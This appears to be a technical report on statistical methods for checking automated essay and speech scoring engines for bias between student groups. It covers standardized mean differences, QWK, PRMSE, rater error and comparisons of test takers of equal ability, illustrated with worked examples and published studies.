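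Every estimate should appear with its confidence interval, whatever the sample size. In *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) simulated models that made errors at the same rate in two groups, and found that small samples could still greatly inflate or deflate the apparent bias. They recommend confidence intervals over p-values because readers easily mistake a non-significant result for evidence of fairness, when it may only mean that the group was too small. For measures without a simple formula, they suggest bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing responses and recording how much the result varies. Bootstrapping measures uncertainty but does not reduce it, because it adds no writing from students outside the original sample.

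Evaluators do not always treat small samples this cautiously. McCaffrey and colleagues give an invented example in which a programme accepts an SMD of 0.12 for one group, partly because the group is small and partly because a review of the question found no fairness problem. The review is relevant, but the group's size is a weak reason, because the true SMD could as easily be worse than 0.12 as better. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) handles a small sample better. It reports a trial of the language model GPT-4 on essays from three tests, including 246 responses from the TOEFL, notes that the sample was too small for subgroup analysis, and lists fairness among the things that need more evidence.

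Another approach is empirical Bayes estimation, which uses the results for all groups to steady the estimate for each one. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. In the simplest version, the evaluator assumes that the engine's true SMDs for the various groups vary around a common average, and estimates that average and variation from the data. The estimate for each group is then a compromise:

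adjusted SMD = B × average SMD + (1 − B) × observed SMD

B = chance variance / (chance variance + true variance between groups)

The chance variance, which is the square of the standard error, is larger for a small group, so B is larger and the adjustment pulls the estimate further towards the average. Suppose the average SMD is zero, true SMDs have a standard deviation of 0.08 between groups, and a group with 60 responses has an observed SMD of −0.20. B is about 0.57, and the adjusted SMD is about −0.09. If the same result came from 770 responses, B would be 0.09 and the adjusted SMD would be −0.18.

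The method also gives the probability that the true SMD is beyond the limit, which is about 41 per cent for the group of 60. A loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, turns this probability into a decision. If missing a real bias is as serious as a false alarm, the evaluator should flag a group only when the probability exceeds 50 per cent, and so would not flag this one. If a missed bias is twice as serious, the threshold falls to about 33 per cent, and the evaluator should investigate. The programme therefore has to state openly how it weighs harm to students against the cost of an investigation.

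*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring*, which appeared in December 2025 in the *Journal of Educational and Behavioral Statistics*, combines empirical Bayes estimation with loss functions to test scoring engines for fairness. It reports that the method outperforms traditional approaches and is robust to small samples. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (2000) used a similar method in an earlier paper in the same journal, *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection*, to flag test questions that work differently for different groups. They found that it performed better than the usual classification rule, especially in small samples.

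Borrowing strength can make an engine look fairer than it is. If the engine works well for nine groups and badly for a small tenth one, the nine good results will pull the tenth group's estimate towards zero. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* describes this problem for estimates of average achievement, where uniform borrowing can seriously bias the results for marginalised groups that differ from the general pattern. Its dynamic alternative adapts the amount of borrowing. With only five or six groups, the estimate of how much true SMDs vary is also uncertain, and the adjusted figures depend heavily on it. An evaluator who uses the method should publish the unadjusted results as well.

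### Whether the human ratings can serve as a yardstick

Two independent ratings of the same response help the evaluator estimate how much of the disagreement between engine and rater comes from the rater. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the error variance of a single rating. If two raters match on 70 per cent of a group's responses and differ by one point on the rest, the average squared difference is 0.30 and the error variance is 0.15. The evaluator needs this figure for each group, because if raters are less consistent about one group's writing, the engine will agree with them less often on that group's responses, even if it is just as accurate as it is for other groups.

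State programmes typically have 10 to 20 per cent of responses rated twice, according to Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency*, written for the scoring company Measurement Incorporated. Zhang and colleagues had second ratings for about 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, a group with 200 responses would have only 20 with two ratings, so it makes sense to collect two for every response from a small group. The second rating also makes the SMD more precise. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.75, comparing the engine with their average cuts the margin for 60 responses from 0.18 to about 0.15.

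Some programmes send large disagreements between raters to a third rater or a supervisor. Palermo considers this unfair when only some responses get a second reading, because the students who wrote them have a chance of a correction that others do not. An evaluator also has reason to keep the original ratings, because the resolved scores do not show how often raters disagree.

Programmes should also assign responses to raters at random. Suppose one team of raters is 0.2 standard deviations harsher than the others. It scores the responses from its own district, which include 60 per cent of the English learners' responses but few of anyone else's. The average human rating for English learners then falls by 0.12 standard deviations, and an engine that scores them correctly will seem to favour them by that amount. If random assignment is impossible, raters can score some of the same responses.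 *Bridging the Grade Gap*, a study of a large politics course, found that a small number of shared responses could correct for differences between graders.

McCaffrey and colleagues advise telling raters as little as possible about the test takers. Hiding names and schools removes one source of prejudice, although a writer's wording can still suggest a first language or a dialect. Several tests can help to detect bias in the ratings:

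- **Compare the gap between groups for each rater.** If the programme assigned responses at random, the gap should be similar for every rater, apart from chance. A rater with a much wider gap may be treating one group differently.
- **Use responses that experts have already scored.** Palermo recommends mixing these in with raters' ordinary work. With enough of them from each group, the programme can see whether raters depart from the experts in one direction for some groups.
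- **Measure features of a dialect.** WestEd describes a 2023 study that built an index of African American English features in student writing to investigate whether students who used them were losing marks. A lower average score would not settle the question, because a scoring guide may reward standard grammar.
- **Change one thing in the text.** The evaluator can correct the spelling in copies of science answers and send the two versions to different raters at random. If the scoring guide ignores spelling, a consistent difference between the versions is evidence of bias.

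### A bias that all the raters share

A little algebra shows why the usual checks fail when an engine has copied a prejudice that all its raters share. Suppose raters deduct the same penalty from every response by a certain group:

human rating = quality − penalty + rater's error

machine score = quality − penalty + engine's error

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves only the engine's error minus the rater's error. The penalty cancels, so it does not appear in the SMD. Agreement measures such as QWK do not show it either, because they are higher when the engine matches the raters' scores, including their mistakes. Adding a second rater does not help if that rater applies the same penalty.

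The comparison can make the worse engine look better. If the penalty is 0.3 points and the standard deviation is one point, an engine that copies the penalty has an SMD of zero for the group. An engine that avoided the penalty would have an SMD of 0.3, and a programme with a limit of 0.10 would flag it for scoring the group too high.

An evaluator needs evidence from outside the ratings to detect a penalty that the raters and the engine share. The most convenient source is often a multiple-choice section of the same test, since its scores don't depend on a rater's opinion. The evaluator can compare the essay scores of students from two groups who have equal multiple-choice scores. If both the raters and the engine give one group lower essay scores, they may share a bias. The group may instead be weaker at writing than at reading, or the multiple-choice questions may favour it. Without this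 kind of evidence, though, the evaluator would have no reason to look further. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring* lists correlations with the multiple-choice sections among the evidence still missing from its GPT-4 trial.

Later grades offer a more independent check. If students from one group earn better marks in writing courses than other students with the same essay score, their essay scores were probably too low. But equal later grades do not prove that the ratings were fair. Suppose true scores average 3.6 in group A and 3.0 in group B, and three quarters of the variance in ratings within each group reflects true differences. Among students with a rating of 3, chance errors will have lowered more of group A's scores, so with fair ratings their true scores would average 3.15, compared with 3.0 in group B. If raters deducted 0.2 points from everyone in group B, the true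 scores of students rated 3 would average 3.15 in both groups, and their later grades would look equal despite the penalty.

Grades also arrive late, exist only for students who enrolled, and come from teachers who may share the raters' prejudices. If several sources still indicate the same penalty, the programme should start with the scoring guide and rater training, because retraining the engine on the old ratings would reproduce the penalty.

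## Measuring the gap between machine and human scores in each group

An evaluator usually computes four statistics for each group. The SMD compares the average machine and human scores. The correlation and QWK measure how closely the two sets of scores match, response by response. PRMSE estimates how well the machine score predicts the true score. The evaluator needs more than one statistic because an engine could rank a group's essays perfectly and still score them all too low.

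### Three versions of the SMD

For any group,

SMD = (average machine score − average human rating) / standard deviation

A positive SMD means that the engine scores the group higher than the raters do. The formula does not specify which standard deviation to use, and McCaffrey and colleagues describe three versions. The first divides by the standard deviation of the human ratings. The second, which Texas uses, divides by the pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of the human and machine variances (squared standard deviations). ETS also uses a third version, which converts both sets of scores to z-scores (the number of standard deviations above or below the overall average) and subtracts the group's average human z-score from its average machine z-score.

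All three versions use standard deviations from the whole sample. If a group's own ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.7, dividing a gap of 0.10 points by that figure would give an SMD of 0.14.

Suppose human ratings and machine scores both average 3.00 over all test takers, with a standard deviation of 1.00 for human ratings and 0.80 for machine scores. In one group, human ratings average 2.60 and machine scores average 2.70.

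| Version | Calculation | SMD |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard deviation | (2.70 − 2.60) / 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Pooled standard deviation | (2.70 − 2.60) / √((1.00² + 0.80²) / 2) | 0.11 |
| z-scores | (2.70 − 3.00) / 0.80 − (2.60 − 3.00) / 1.00 | 0.025 |

If the programme flags any SMD above 0.10, this engine narrowly passes with the human standard deviation, fails with the pooled one and passes easily with z-scores.

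The versions differ because the machine scores are less spread out than the human ratings. This is normal, since regression predictions stay close to the average when the features are weak predictors of quality. In one of McCaffrey and colleagues' worked examples, the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.96 and the engine's scores 0.75, and the engine gives fewer 1s and 5s than the raters do. Such compression raises the average machine score of a low-scoring group even if the engine doesn't use group membership. Converting to z-scores removes the compression from the comparison.

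The right version depends on what the programme does with the scores. McCaffrey and colleagues advise evaluating scores on the scale the programme will use. If students receive the raw machine scores, the group in the example gains 0.10 points, and the z-score version understates the gain. If the programme first rescales the machine scores to a standard deviation of 1.00, the group's average becomes 3.00 − 0.30 / 0.80 = 2.625, and the gain shrinks to 0.025.

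Stretching can also create a gap. If the group's average machine score had been 2.60, the same as the raters' average, stretching would lower it to 2.50. The evaluation plan should therefore specify the formula in advance, along with the groups and limits.

### Correlation and QWK within a group

The correlation, r, is the covariance of the machine and human scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It shows how consistently the engine gives higher scores to the responses that raters also scored higher. A constant error does not affect it, so if the engine took a full point off every English learner's essay, the correlation within that group would stay the same.

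QWK does take account of such an error, but only weakly:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores for a response) / (average squared difference if machine and human scores were paired at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The same formula can be written in terms of the correlation, the machine and human standard deviations (s_M and s_H) and the difference between the two averages (d):

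QWK = 2 × r × s_M × s_H / (s_M² + s_H² + d²)

If machine and human scores have a correlation of 0.75 and both have a standard deviation of 1, QWK is 0.750 when their averages match and 0.746 when they differ by 0.10. A group can therefore have a respectable QWK even when its SMD is at the customary limit.

A group can have a lower QWK even when the engine's errors for it are no larger, because QWK also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Suppose the average squared difference between machine and human scores is 0.40 for everyone. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, QWK is 1 − 0.40 / 2 = 0.80. In a group whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.7, errors of the same size give 1 − 0.40 / 0.98 = 0.59. The evaluator should compare the group's QWK with the QWK between two human raters in the same group, which a narrow spread also lowers. Comparing QWK between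 tests is risky too, because it tends to be lower on short scales, such as 0 to 2, while the rate of exact matches tends to be higher.

None of these statistics covers responses the evaluator leaves out. The Texas Education Agency removed every response that the engine or raters had marked with a special code. In spring 2024 the engine automatically gave zero to essays of eight words or fewer (4.7 per cent of all essays), to essays consisting mostly of text copied from the passage or question (3.9 per cent), and to essays written mainly in Spanish (0.1 per cent). English learners may well receive these zeros more often than other students, and the difference would not appear in their SMD or QWK. An evaluator should report the rate of automatic zeros for each group and ask raters to check a sample of them.

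### Where the customary limits come from

Most programmes take their limits from Williamson and colleagues. The correlation or QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the figure for two human raters. Their limits for the SMD are 0.15 overall and 0.10 for each group, although some programmes allow 0.15 for groups too. Texas adds a limit from PARCC, a consortium of states that shared tests. The rate at which the engine exactly matches a human score may be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which two human raters match each other.

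The 0.70 figure has some basis. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain that at a correlation of 0.70 the engine accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. But this doesn't show why half is the right amount, and the reasoning applies better to correlation than to QWK. McCaffrey and colleagues add that programmes often expect a reliability of 0.70 from human raters, and that ETS and other organisations have used similar limits productively. That experience is weaker evidence for small groups, because a programme could score one too low for years without anybody noticing.

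Both of these ETS documents present 0.10 and 0.15 as conventions and do not derive them. If scores follow a bell curve, losing 0.10 standard deviations on a question moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 46th, and losing 0.15 moves the student to the 44th. There is a good argument for a stricter limit for groups than for the whole population, because a programme can correct an error that affects everyone equally by adding a constant to all the scores, but this leaves a gap between groups unchanged.

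Requirements for agreement with human raters make sense only if the raters are reasonably consistent. At ETS, when the QWK between two raters was below 0.60, the engines trained on their ratings were nearly always too inaccurate to use.

### Removing the raters' errors

Even an engine that always gave the true score would correlate with a single rater at only the square root of the correlation between two raters. If two raters correlate at 0.40, that engine reaches only 0.63, below the 0.70 minimum.

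Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*. One engine's scores correlated at 0.69 with the average of two inconsistent raters and at 0.86 with the average of two consistent ones. Comparing the engine with human agreement did not remove the effect of rater inconsistency. The engine agreed with the raters better than they agreed with each other, by 0.05 when the raters were consistent and by 0.30 when they were not. If raters score a group's writing inconsistently, an engine could therefore miss the 0.70 limit for that group and still easily pass the test against human agreement.

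PRMSE avoids this by estimating the raters' error and subtracting it. With one human rating for each response, the calculation is:

engine's error = average of (machine score − human rating)² − error variance of a rating

true-score variance = variance of human ratings − error variance of a rating

PRMSE = 1 − engine's error / true-score variance

The error variance comes from the double-rated responses. A PRMSE of 1 means the engine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average. In the simulation, PRMSE stayed close to the correct value of 0.80, ranging from 0.76 to 0.82, whichever raters Loukina and colleagues used. The method assumes that rating errors are random and average out to zero, so it cannot correct for a prejudice that all the raters share.

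It also needs many responses with two ratings. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With 100 such responses and raters of average consistency, estimates for the same engine differed by as much as 0.26. Many subgroups are too small for a useful estimate. The true value cannot exceed 1, so an estimate above 1 is a sign that the sample is inadequate.

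A narrow spread of scores lowers PRMSE, just as it lowers QWK. An engine with a mean squared error of 0.19 has a PRMSE of 0.75 where the true-score variance is 0.75, but only 0.46 where the variance is 0.35. It helps to report the engine's error for each group alongside the PRMSE.

### The three parts of PRMSE

Casabianca and colleagues split PRMSE into three parts:

PRMSE = ρ² − δ² − ρ²(1 − γ)²

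- **Correlation with the true score (ρ).** The evaluator estimates this by dividing the correlation between machine and human scores by the square root of the correlation between two raters.
- **Mean shift (δ).** This is the average machine score minus the average human rating, divided by the standard deviation of the true scores.
- **Scale (γ).** This is the standard deviation of the machine scores divided by ρ times the standard deviation of the true scores. PRMSE is highest when γ is 1.

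Suppose that in one group the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, two raters correlate at 0.75, and the engine also correlates at 0.75 with a single rater. The standard deviation of the true scores is then √0.75, or 0.87, and ρ is 0.75 / √0.75, also 0.87. With no mean shift and an ideal scale, PRMSE is 0.75. If the engine scores the group 0.10 points too low, δ² is 0.013 and PRMSE falls only to about 0.74. The SMD is therefore still needed to check a group's average.

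After training, a programme can adjust the overall average and scale of the machine scores by adding or multiplying by a constant. These adjustments cannot improve the correlation with human scores, which depends on the information the engine extracts from the responses and on the ratings used to train it.

### How a lower PRMSE changes reported scores

To find out how much these parts matter, Casabianca and colleagues used a test of English proficiency for school students, with 26 multiple-choice reading questions and six written ones. One written question asked students to describe a picture and was scored from 0 to 2. The engine's PRMSE for this question was 0.986. The researchers degraded the engine's scores on it in different ways, recalculated the written-language scores of 11,532 students, and compared them with scores based on human ratings. They repeated the analysis for shorter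 tests, the shortest with 13 multiple-choice questions and three written ones.

| Scores used for the question | PRMSE | Typical change in test score, full test | Students at the same performance level, full test | Students at the same performance level, shortest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's actual scores | 0.986 | 2.5 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Noise added (ρ = 0.78) | 0.603 | 7.4 | 97.5% | 95.8% |
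| Average shifted (δ = 0.57) | 0.661 | 2.9 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Scale stretched (γ = 1.56) | 0.678 | 2.6 | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The typical change is the square root of the average squared difference. On the scale used, students' scores have a standard deviation of about 60. Adding noise changed scores on the full test far more than the other two kinds of damage did, although all three left PRMSE between 0.60 and 0.68. A programme with a low PRMSE should therefore find out which part is responsible.

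The mean shift had little effect on the full test, but this does not establish how large a subgroup gap is safe. The researchers rounded the machine scores to whole numbers before calculating test scores, which reduced the shift from about 0.33 points to 0.09 (the question's average rose from 1.44 to 1.53). They also shifted all students' scores together and re-estimated the question's difficulty each time. Re-estimating compensates for a question that has become easier for everyone, but it would not compensate for a shift that affected only one group.

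Casabianca and colleagues suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70 unless other evidence supports the scores. McCaffrey and colleagues use the same minimum and treat scores with a PRMSE above 0.95 as largely interchangeable with human ratings. Between these values, the programme has to justify its own threshold, which can be lower if the scores are supported by evidence beyond their agreement with human ratings. For example, McCaffrey and colleagues consider 0.75 sufficient for a high-stakes test with only two essays because the programme averages the engine's score with a human rating and has years of experience with a similar engine.

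An engine with a PRMSE above 0.95 can still score a small group much too low, although they also write that such a value leaves little opportunity for bias across subgroups. Suppose an engine scores 90 per cent of students perfectly and the other 10 per cent too low by 0.7 standard deviations of the true scores. Its average squared error is 0.10 × 0.7² = 0.049 of the true-score variance, so its overall PRMSE is still 0.951.

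The statistics can also conflict. Casabianca and colleagues mention, without explaining the conflict, a question with an excellent QWK (0.86) and SMD (0.01) but a PRMSE of only 0.25. If all the figures came from the same responses, a QWK of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.43, or at least 0.72 if the machine and human scores were equally spread out. The figures therefore probably come from different samples, or from an unreliable estimate of the true-score variance. In one of McCaffrey and colleagues' worked examples, a question with the same QWK and almost the same SMD has a PRMSE of 0.82. An evaluator who finds a conflict this large should check how many responses were double-rated and how the programme chose them before deciding which figure to trust.

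### From one question to the whole test

A gap on one question usually has little effect on the total score, but gaps on several questions can add up. Suppose a test has six written questions, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with scores on each of the others. The standard deviation of the written section is then √(6 + 30 × 0.5), or about 4.6. If the test also has a multiple-choice section with a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.7 with the written section, the standard deviation of the whole test is about 8.8. The table shows a group's SMD if the engine scores the group 0.10 points too low on one written question or on all six.

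| Level | One question affected | All six questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Each affected question | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Written section | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Whole test | −0.01 | −0.07 |

When all six questions are affected, each one is exactly at the 0.10 limit, but the section is beyond it. The errors add up in full, while the section's standard deviation grows more slowly because students who do well on one question do not always do well on the next. A programme that checked only individual questions would miss this. If the engine scored the group too low on three questions and too high on the other three, the section average could show no gap even though all six questions had one.

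McCaffrey and colleagues recommend comparing machine and human scores for each question, for the section and, where feasible, for the whole test. A faulty question matters even if it has little effect on the total, because its score may still reflect something other than the skill it is meant to measure. To check the section, a programme needs some students with two human ratings on every written question. Double-rating a different random sample for each question would leave few such students, particularly in small groups.

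If the group's average is at the pass mark and its scores are as spread out as everyone else's, a gap of 0.07 standard deviations on the whole test means that about 27 in every 1,000 members fail when they would have passed with human ratings. If the gap affects only one question, the number is about 5.

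## Comparing test takers of equal ability

According to the review *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), testing programmes usually check an engine's fairness only with the SMD. This comparison of averages can mislead because it does not separate two possible problems. An engine may give different scores to equally good responses from two groups. It may also score very strong or very weak responses less accurately, whichever group wrote them, and one group may produce more of these responses. The two problems need different fixes, and their effects can cancel out in the average. An evaluator can separate them by comparing test takers of equal ability, but this is difficult because ability cannot be observed directly.

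### Three measures of fairness

*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) proposed three measures of fairness. Each starts from the engine's error on a response, S − H, where S is the machine score and H is the human rating. A regression then tests how well a test taker's group predicts the errors.

| Measure | What the regression predicts | Predictors |
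|---|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy | Squared error, (S − H)² | Group |
| Overall score difference | Error, S − H | Group |
| Conditional score difference | Error, S − H | Human rating and group, compared with human rating alone |

R² is the share of the variation in errors that the predictors account for. For the conditional score difference, the evaluator fits one regression with the human rating alone and another that adds the group, and reports the increase in R². An increase of zero means that the group accounts for no variation in errors beyond what the human rating already accounts for.

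Overall score accuracy shows whether the engine's errors, too high or too low, are larger for some groups. Overall score difference shows whether the engine scores some groups higher or lower than raters do, much as the SMD does. Conditional score difference shows whether such a gap remains among responses with the same rating.

R² can be low even when an engine's average error for a small group is large. Suppose an engine scores 2 per cent of test takers half a point too low, and its errors otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.55 points. The R² for the overall score difference is only about 0.016. Loukina and colleagues avoided this problem by using groups of equal size, but most testing programmes can't, so an evaluator should also report the average error for each group in score points.

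### An engine that knew nothing about language

The study used 26,710 recorded answers from 4,452 people who took a test of spoken English. Equal numbers had Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish as their first language. Raters had scored each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers trained their engines on three quarters of the answers and tested them on the rest.

They began with simulated engines, whose fairness they could control. For one, they added random noise to the human ratings and trained a regression on the result. The engine had no information about test takers' first languages, and its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.83, higher than for most real engines. Yet its SMD was −0.13 for German speakers and 0.11 for Japanese speakers, both outside the customary limit of ±0.10.

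Differences in the groups' average ratings caused this. German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29, compared with about 2.76 overall. When the researchers drew a smaller sample with the same mix of ratings in every group, all of this engine's SMDs fell below 0.02.

Another simulated engine predicted scores from the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test, without using their answers. It gave people roughly the average score for their country, so its overall score difference was almost zero (R² of 0.002), and it looked fairer on that measure than the engine based on noisy ratings (R² of 0.058). The problem showed up in the conditional score difference, which had an R² of 0.207 for this engine and was not significant for the other.

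### Why scores move towards the mean

Regression makes cautious predictions, which stay close to the overall average when the evidence is noisy. For the simulated engine, the predicted score was

predicted score = overall mean + r² × (noisy rating − overall mean)

With r = 0.83, r² is 0.69. The noise averages out over a large group, so German speakers should average 2.76 + 0.69 × (3.35 − 2.76) = 3.17. Loukina and colleagues report 3.16. The same formula raises the scores of Japanese speakers, who are below the mean.

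They calculated their SMDs from z-scores, which correct for the narrower spread of the machine scores but remove only part of this pull. The remaining part is (1 − r) times the group's distance from the mean. German speakers were about 0.79 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.17 × 0.79 is 0.13, the size of the gap in the study. An engine that assigned scores at random, with r close to zero, had an SMD of −0.78 for German speakers, almost their full distance from the mean.

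Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey give a more general formula in a chapter of *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (Yaneva and von Davier, 2023). It applies to an engine that treats everyone with the same true score alike and whose scores are the best linear prediction of true scores:

average machine score − average human rating = −(1 − ρ²) × (group's average − overall average)

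Here ρ is the correlation between machine scores and true scores, and ρ² is the engine's PRMSE if its scores have the ideal average and scale. Such an engine with the customary minimum PRMSE of 0.70 reaches the 0.10 limit for any group whose average is a third of a standard deviation from the overall mean. Many subgroups on school tests are at least that far from the mean.

Stretching the machine scores to match the spread of the human ratings reduces the problem. Johnson and McCaffrey show that stretching removes the gap completely if the engine agrees with a rater as well as two raters agree with each other. ETS often stretched scores when Williamson and colleagues recommended the SMD, so the SMD suited the engines of that time better than it suits engines with unstretched scores.

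An average gap between human and machine scores can be hard to interpret. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) compared GPT-4o's scores with those of human raters. The Hechinger Report, which saw a draft, reported that across 13,121 school essays, the model scored about 0.9 points lower than the raters for white, Black and Hispanic students, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. Asian American students also had the highest human ratings, and the model gave the top score of 6 to three essays, while the raters gave it to 732. The extra loss could come from the model rarely giving high scores, from something specific to these students' writing, or from both. The students lose the points in any case, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

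*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that engines agreed well with raters on fully correct and fully incorrect answers and made most of their errors on answers of middling quality. Such an engine would be less accurate overall for a group that wrote many partly correct answers, even if it scored that group's answers the same way as everyone else's.

### A real engine with conflicting results

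Loukina and colleagues then tested a real speech-scoring engine on the same recordings. It used 77 features of pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary, and its scores correlated at 0.71 with the human ratings. They also built two variants, a set of six engines each trained on speakers of a different first language, and an engine that used only the 34 features that varied least with first language among answers with the same rating.

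| Engine | Correlation with ratings | Overall score difference (R²) | Conditional score difference (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | 0.71 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| Separate engine for each language | 0.72 | Not significant | 0.135 |
| 34 features | 0.67 | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The engine with 77 features scored German speakers an average of 0.11 points lower than Spanish speakers, relative to the human ratings. But among speakers with the same human rating, it scored German speakers 0.16 points higher than Spanish speakers.

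The pull towards the mean accounts for the reversal. German speakers' ratings averaged 0.43 points higher than Spanish speakers', so the pull lowered their engine scores by about 0.27 points. Subtracting 0.27 from their conditional advantage of 0.16 gives −0.11. For Japanese speakers, the pull worked in the other direction and hid a larger difference. The engine scored them 0.33 points lower than Spanish speakers with the same rating, but the overall score difference between the two groups was not significant.

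The SMD would have triggered an investigation for Japanese speakers (−0.26) but not for German speakers (0.08).

Training a separate engine for each language removed the overall score difference, because each engine's predictions centred on its own group's average. It also more than doubled the conditional score difference, since two people who spoke equally well could now get different scores because they had different first languages. A developer who tries only to eliminate average gaps may end up with an engine like this, even if it isn't given the test takers' first languages, when other features reveal them.

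Dropping 43 features halved the conditional score difference but made the overall one worse. The correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.67, so the engine accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in ratings instead of 50. The SMD for Japanese speakers improved only to −0.18, still well outside the limit, so the smaller engine would have needed further work before use.

### Equal ratings do not mean equal ability

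The conditional score difference uses a human rating in place of the test taker's ability. Loukina and colleagues acknowledged this simplification, but it can make a fair engine look biased because ratings contain chance errors.

Suppose true scores average 4 in group A and 3 in group B. Within each group, the ratings have a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of their variance reflects true differences between responses and the rest is rater error. Among responses that a rater scored 4, more of group B's got there through a generous rating, because 4 is well above that group's average. The expected true score for a response is

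expected true score = group mean + 0.7 × (rating − group mean)

This gives 4.0 for group A and 3 + 0.7 × (4 − 3) = 3.7 for group B. Among responses with the same rating, an engine that reproduced every true score perfectly would score group A's 0.3 points higher on average than group B's. The gap is 0.3 at every rating because it equals (1 − 0.7) times the difference between the group means, so the group with the lower mean always appears to lose points.

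*Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the same effect for selection decisions, where people admitted on a noisy score tend to be weaker than their scores indicate. The average quality of those admitted can therefore differ between groups even if the selection was unbiased.

Rating error probably accounts for a large part of the conditional gaps in the speech study, where two raters' scores correlated at only 0.66. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a reliability of about 0.58 within each language group and suggests that the engine's scores rose by about 0.7 points for each point of true score. Even if the engine had treated all speakers alike, German speakers would have appeared to gain (1 − 0.58) × 0.43 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13 points over Spanish speakers with the same rating, which is most of the 0.16 points in the study. For Japanese speakers, rating error would account for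 roughly 0.19 of the 0.33 points, so the engine probably did underscore them, but by less than the study suggests.

Drawing a sample in which every group has the same mix of ratings doesn't help, because it also matches people on ratings instead of true scores. This method worked for the simulated engines only because the researchers built them from the ratings.

Other studies use the same three measures, including *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024), which also treats essay ratings as a stand-in for students' language proficiency. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applied them to essays from a French certification test and found no bias by gender, language or task in the full set. It found small effects of language and task only among essays with weak rater agreement. Ratings are least reliable as a measure of ability for these essays, so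 noise in the ratings may have contributed to the effects.

### Conditioning on the true score

Johnson and McCaffrey propose two ways to compare test takers with equal true scores. Both use double-rated responses to estimate the raters' error variance.

The simpler method is errors-in-variables regression, an ordinary regression with a correction for noise in a predictor. For two groups, the calculation has two steps:

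slope = covariance of machine scores and ratings / (variance of ratings − error variance)

adjusted gap = gap in machine scores − slope × gap in human ratings

The evaluator calculates the variances and the covariance within groups. Suppose the ratings in the invented example have a variance of 1 within each group, of which 0.3 is error. Because the engine reproduces true scores, its covariance with the ratings is 0.7. Without the correction, the slope is 0.7 / 1 = 0.7, and the adjusted gap is 1 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.3, the same false result as before. With the correction, the slope is 0.7 / (1 − 0.3) = 1, and the adjusted gap is zero.

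The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the error variance. If the evaluator estimated it at 0.2 instead of 0.3, the slope would be 0.875 and a false gap of 0.125 would remain. An error of this size is quite possible with a small double-rated sample.

The other method is structural equation modelling, which treats the true score as an unobserved quantity that influences both the human and machine scores. The evaluator fits one model in which the relationship between true and machine scores can differ by group, and another in which it must be the same for all groups. If the flexible model fits much better, the engine is treating groups differently. This method can also detect when an engine's scores are more erratic for one group, which a comparison of averages would miss.

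Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022) had earlier developed a third approach in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*. It combines the human and machine scores into a single number that holds all the information the two contain about the true score. The evaluator then looks for differences between groups among responses with the same combined number. Johnson and McCaffrey leave open how this approach compares with their later methods.

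Like PRMSE, all these methods assume that the raters share no prejudice against a group. The structural equation model also assumes that raters are equally consistent for every group and that scores roughly follow a bell curve. The bell-curve assumption is doubtful for a question with only three or four possible scores.

Johnson and McCaffrey tried both their methods on three reading questions from a large school assessment. Each question had between 16,000 and 19,000 responses, about 5 per cent of which had a second rating. They deliberately used a basic engine that predicted scores from pairs of adjacent characters in a response. They found significant differences between ethnic groups on all three questions with the structural equation model, but on only two with the regression.

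With so many responses, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so their size matters more. On the first two questions, the largest adjusted gap between any two groups was under 0.06 points. On the third, the adjusted gap between Asian students and American Indian and Alaska Native students was 0.22 points on a four-point scale, in favour of Asian students. That is about a third of a standard deviation of the machine scores, which would be hard to defend on most tests.

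### Finding the features responsible

An evaluator who finds a gap between equally able test takers can look for its source by analysing differential feature functioning, which means checking whether each feature's values differ between groups among responses with the same overall score. Loukina and colleagues used this analysis to choose their 34 features. After they controlled for the human rating, first language accounted for anywhere from under 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent of the variation in a feature, and they dropped every feature for which it accounted for more than 3 per cent.

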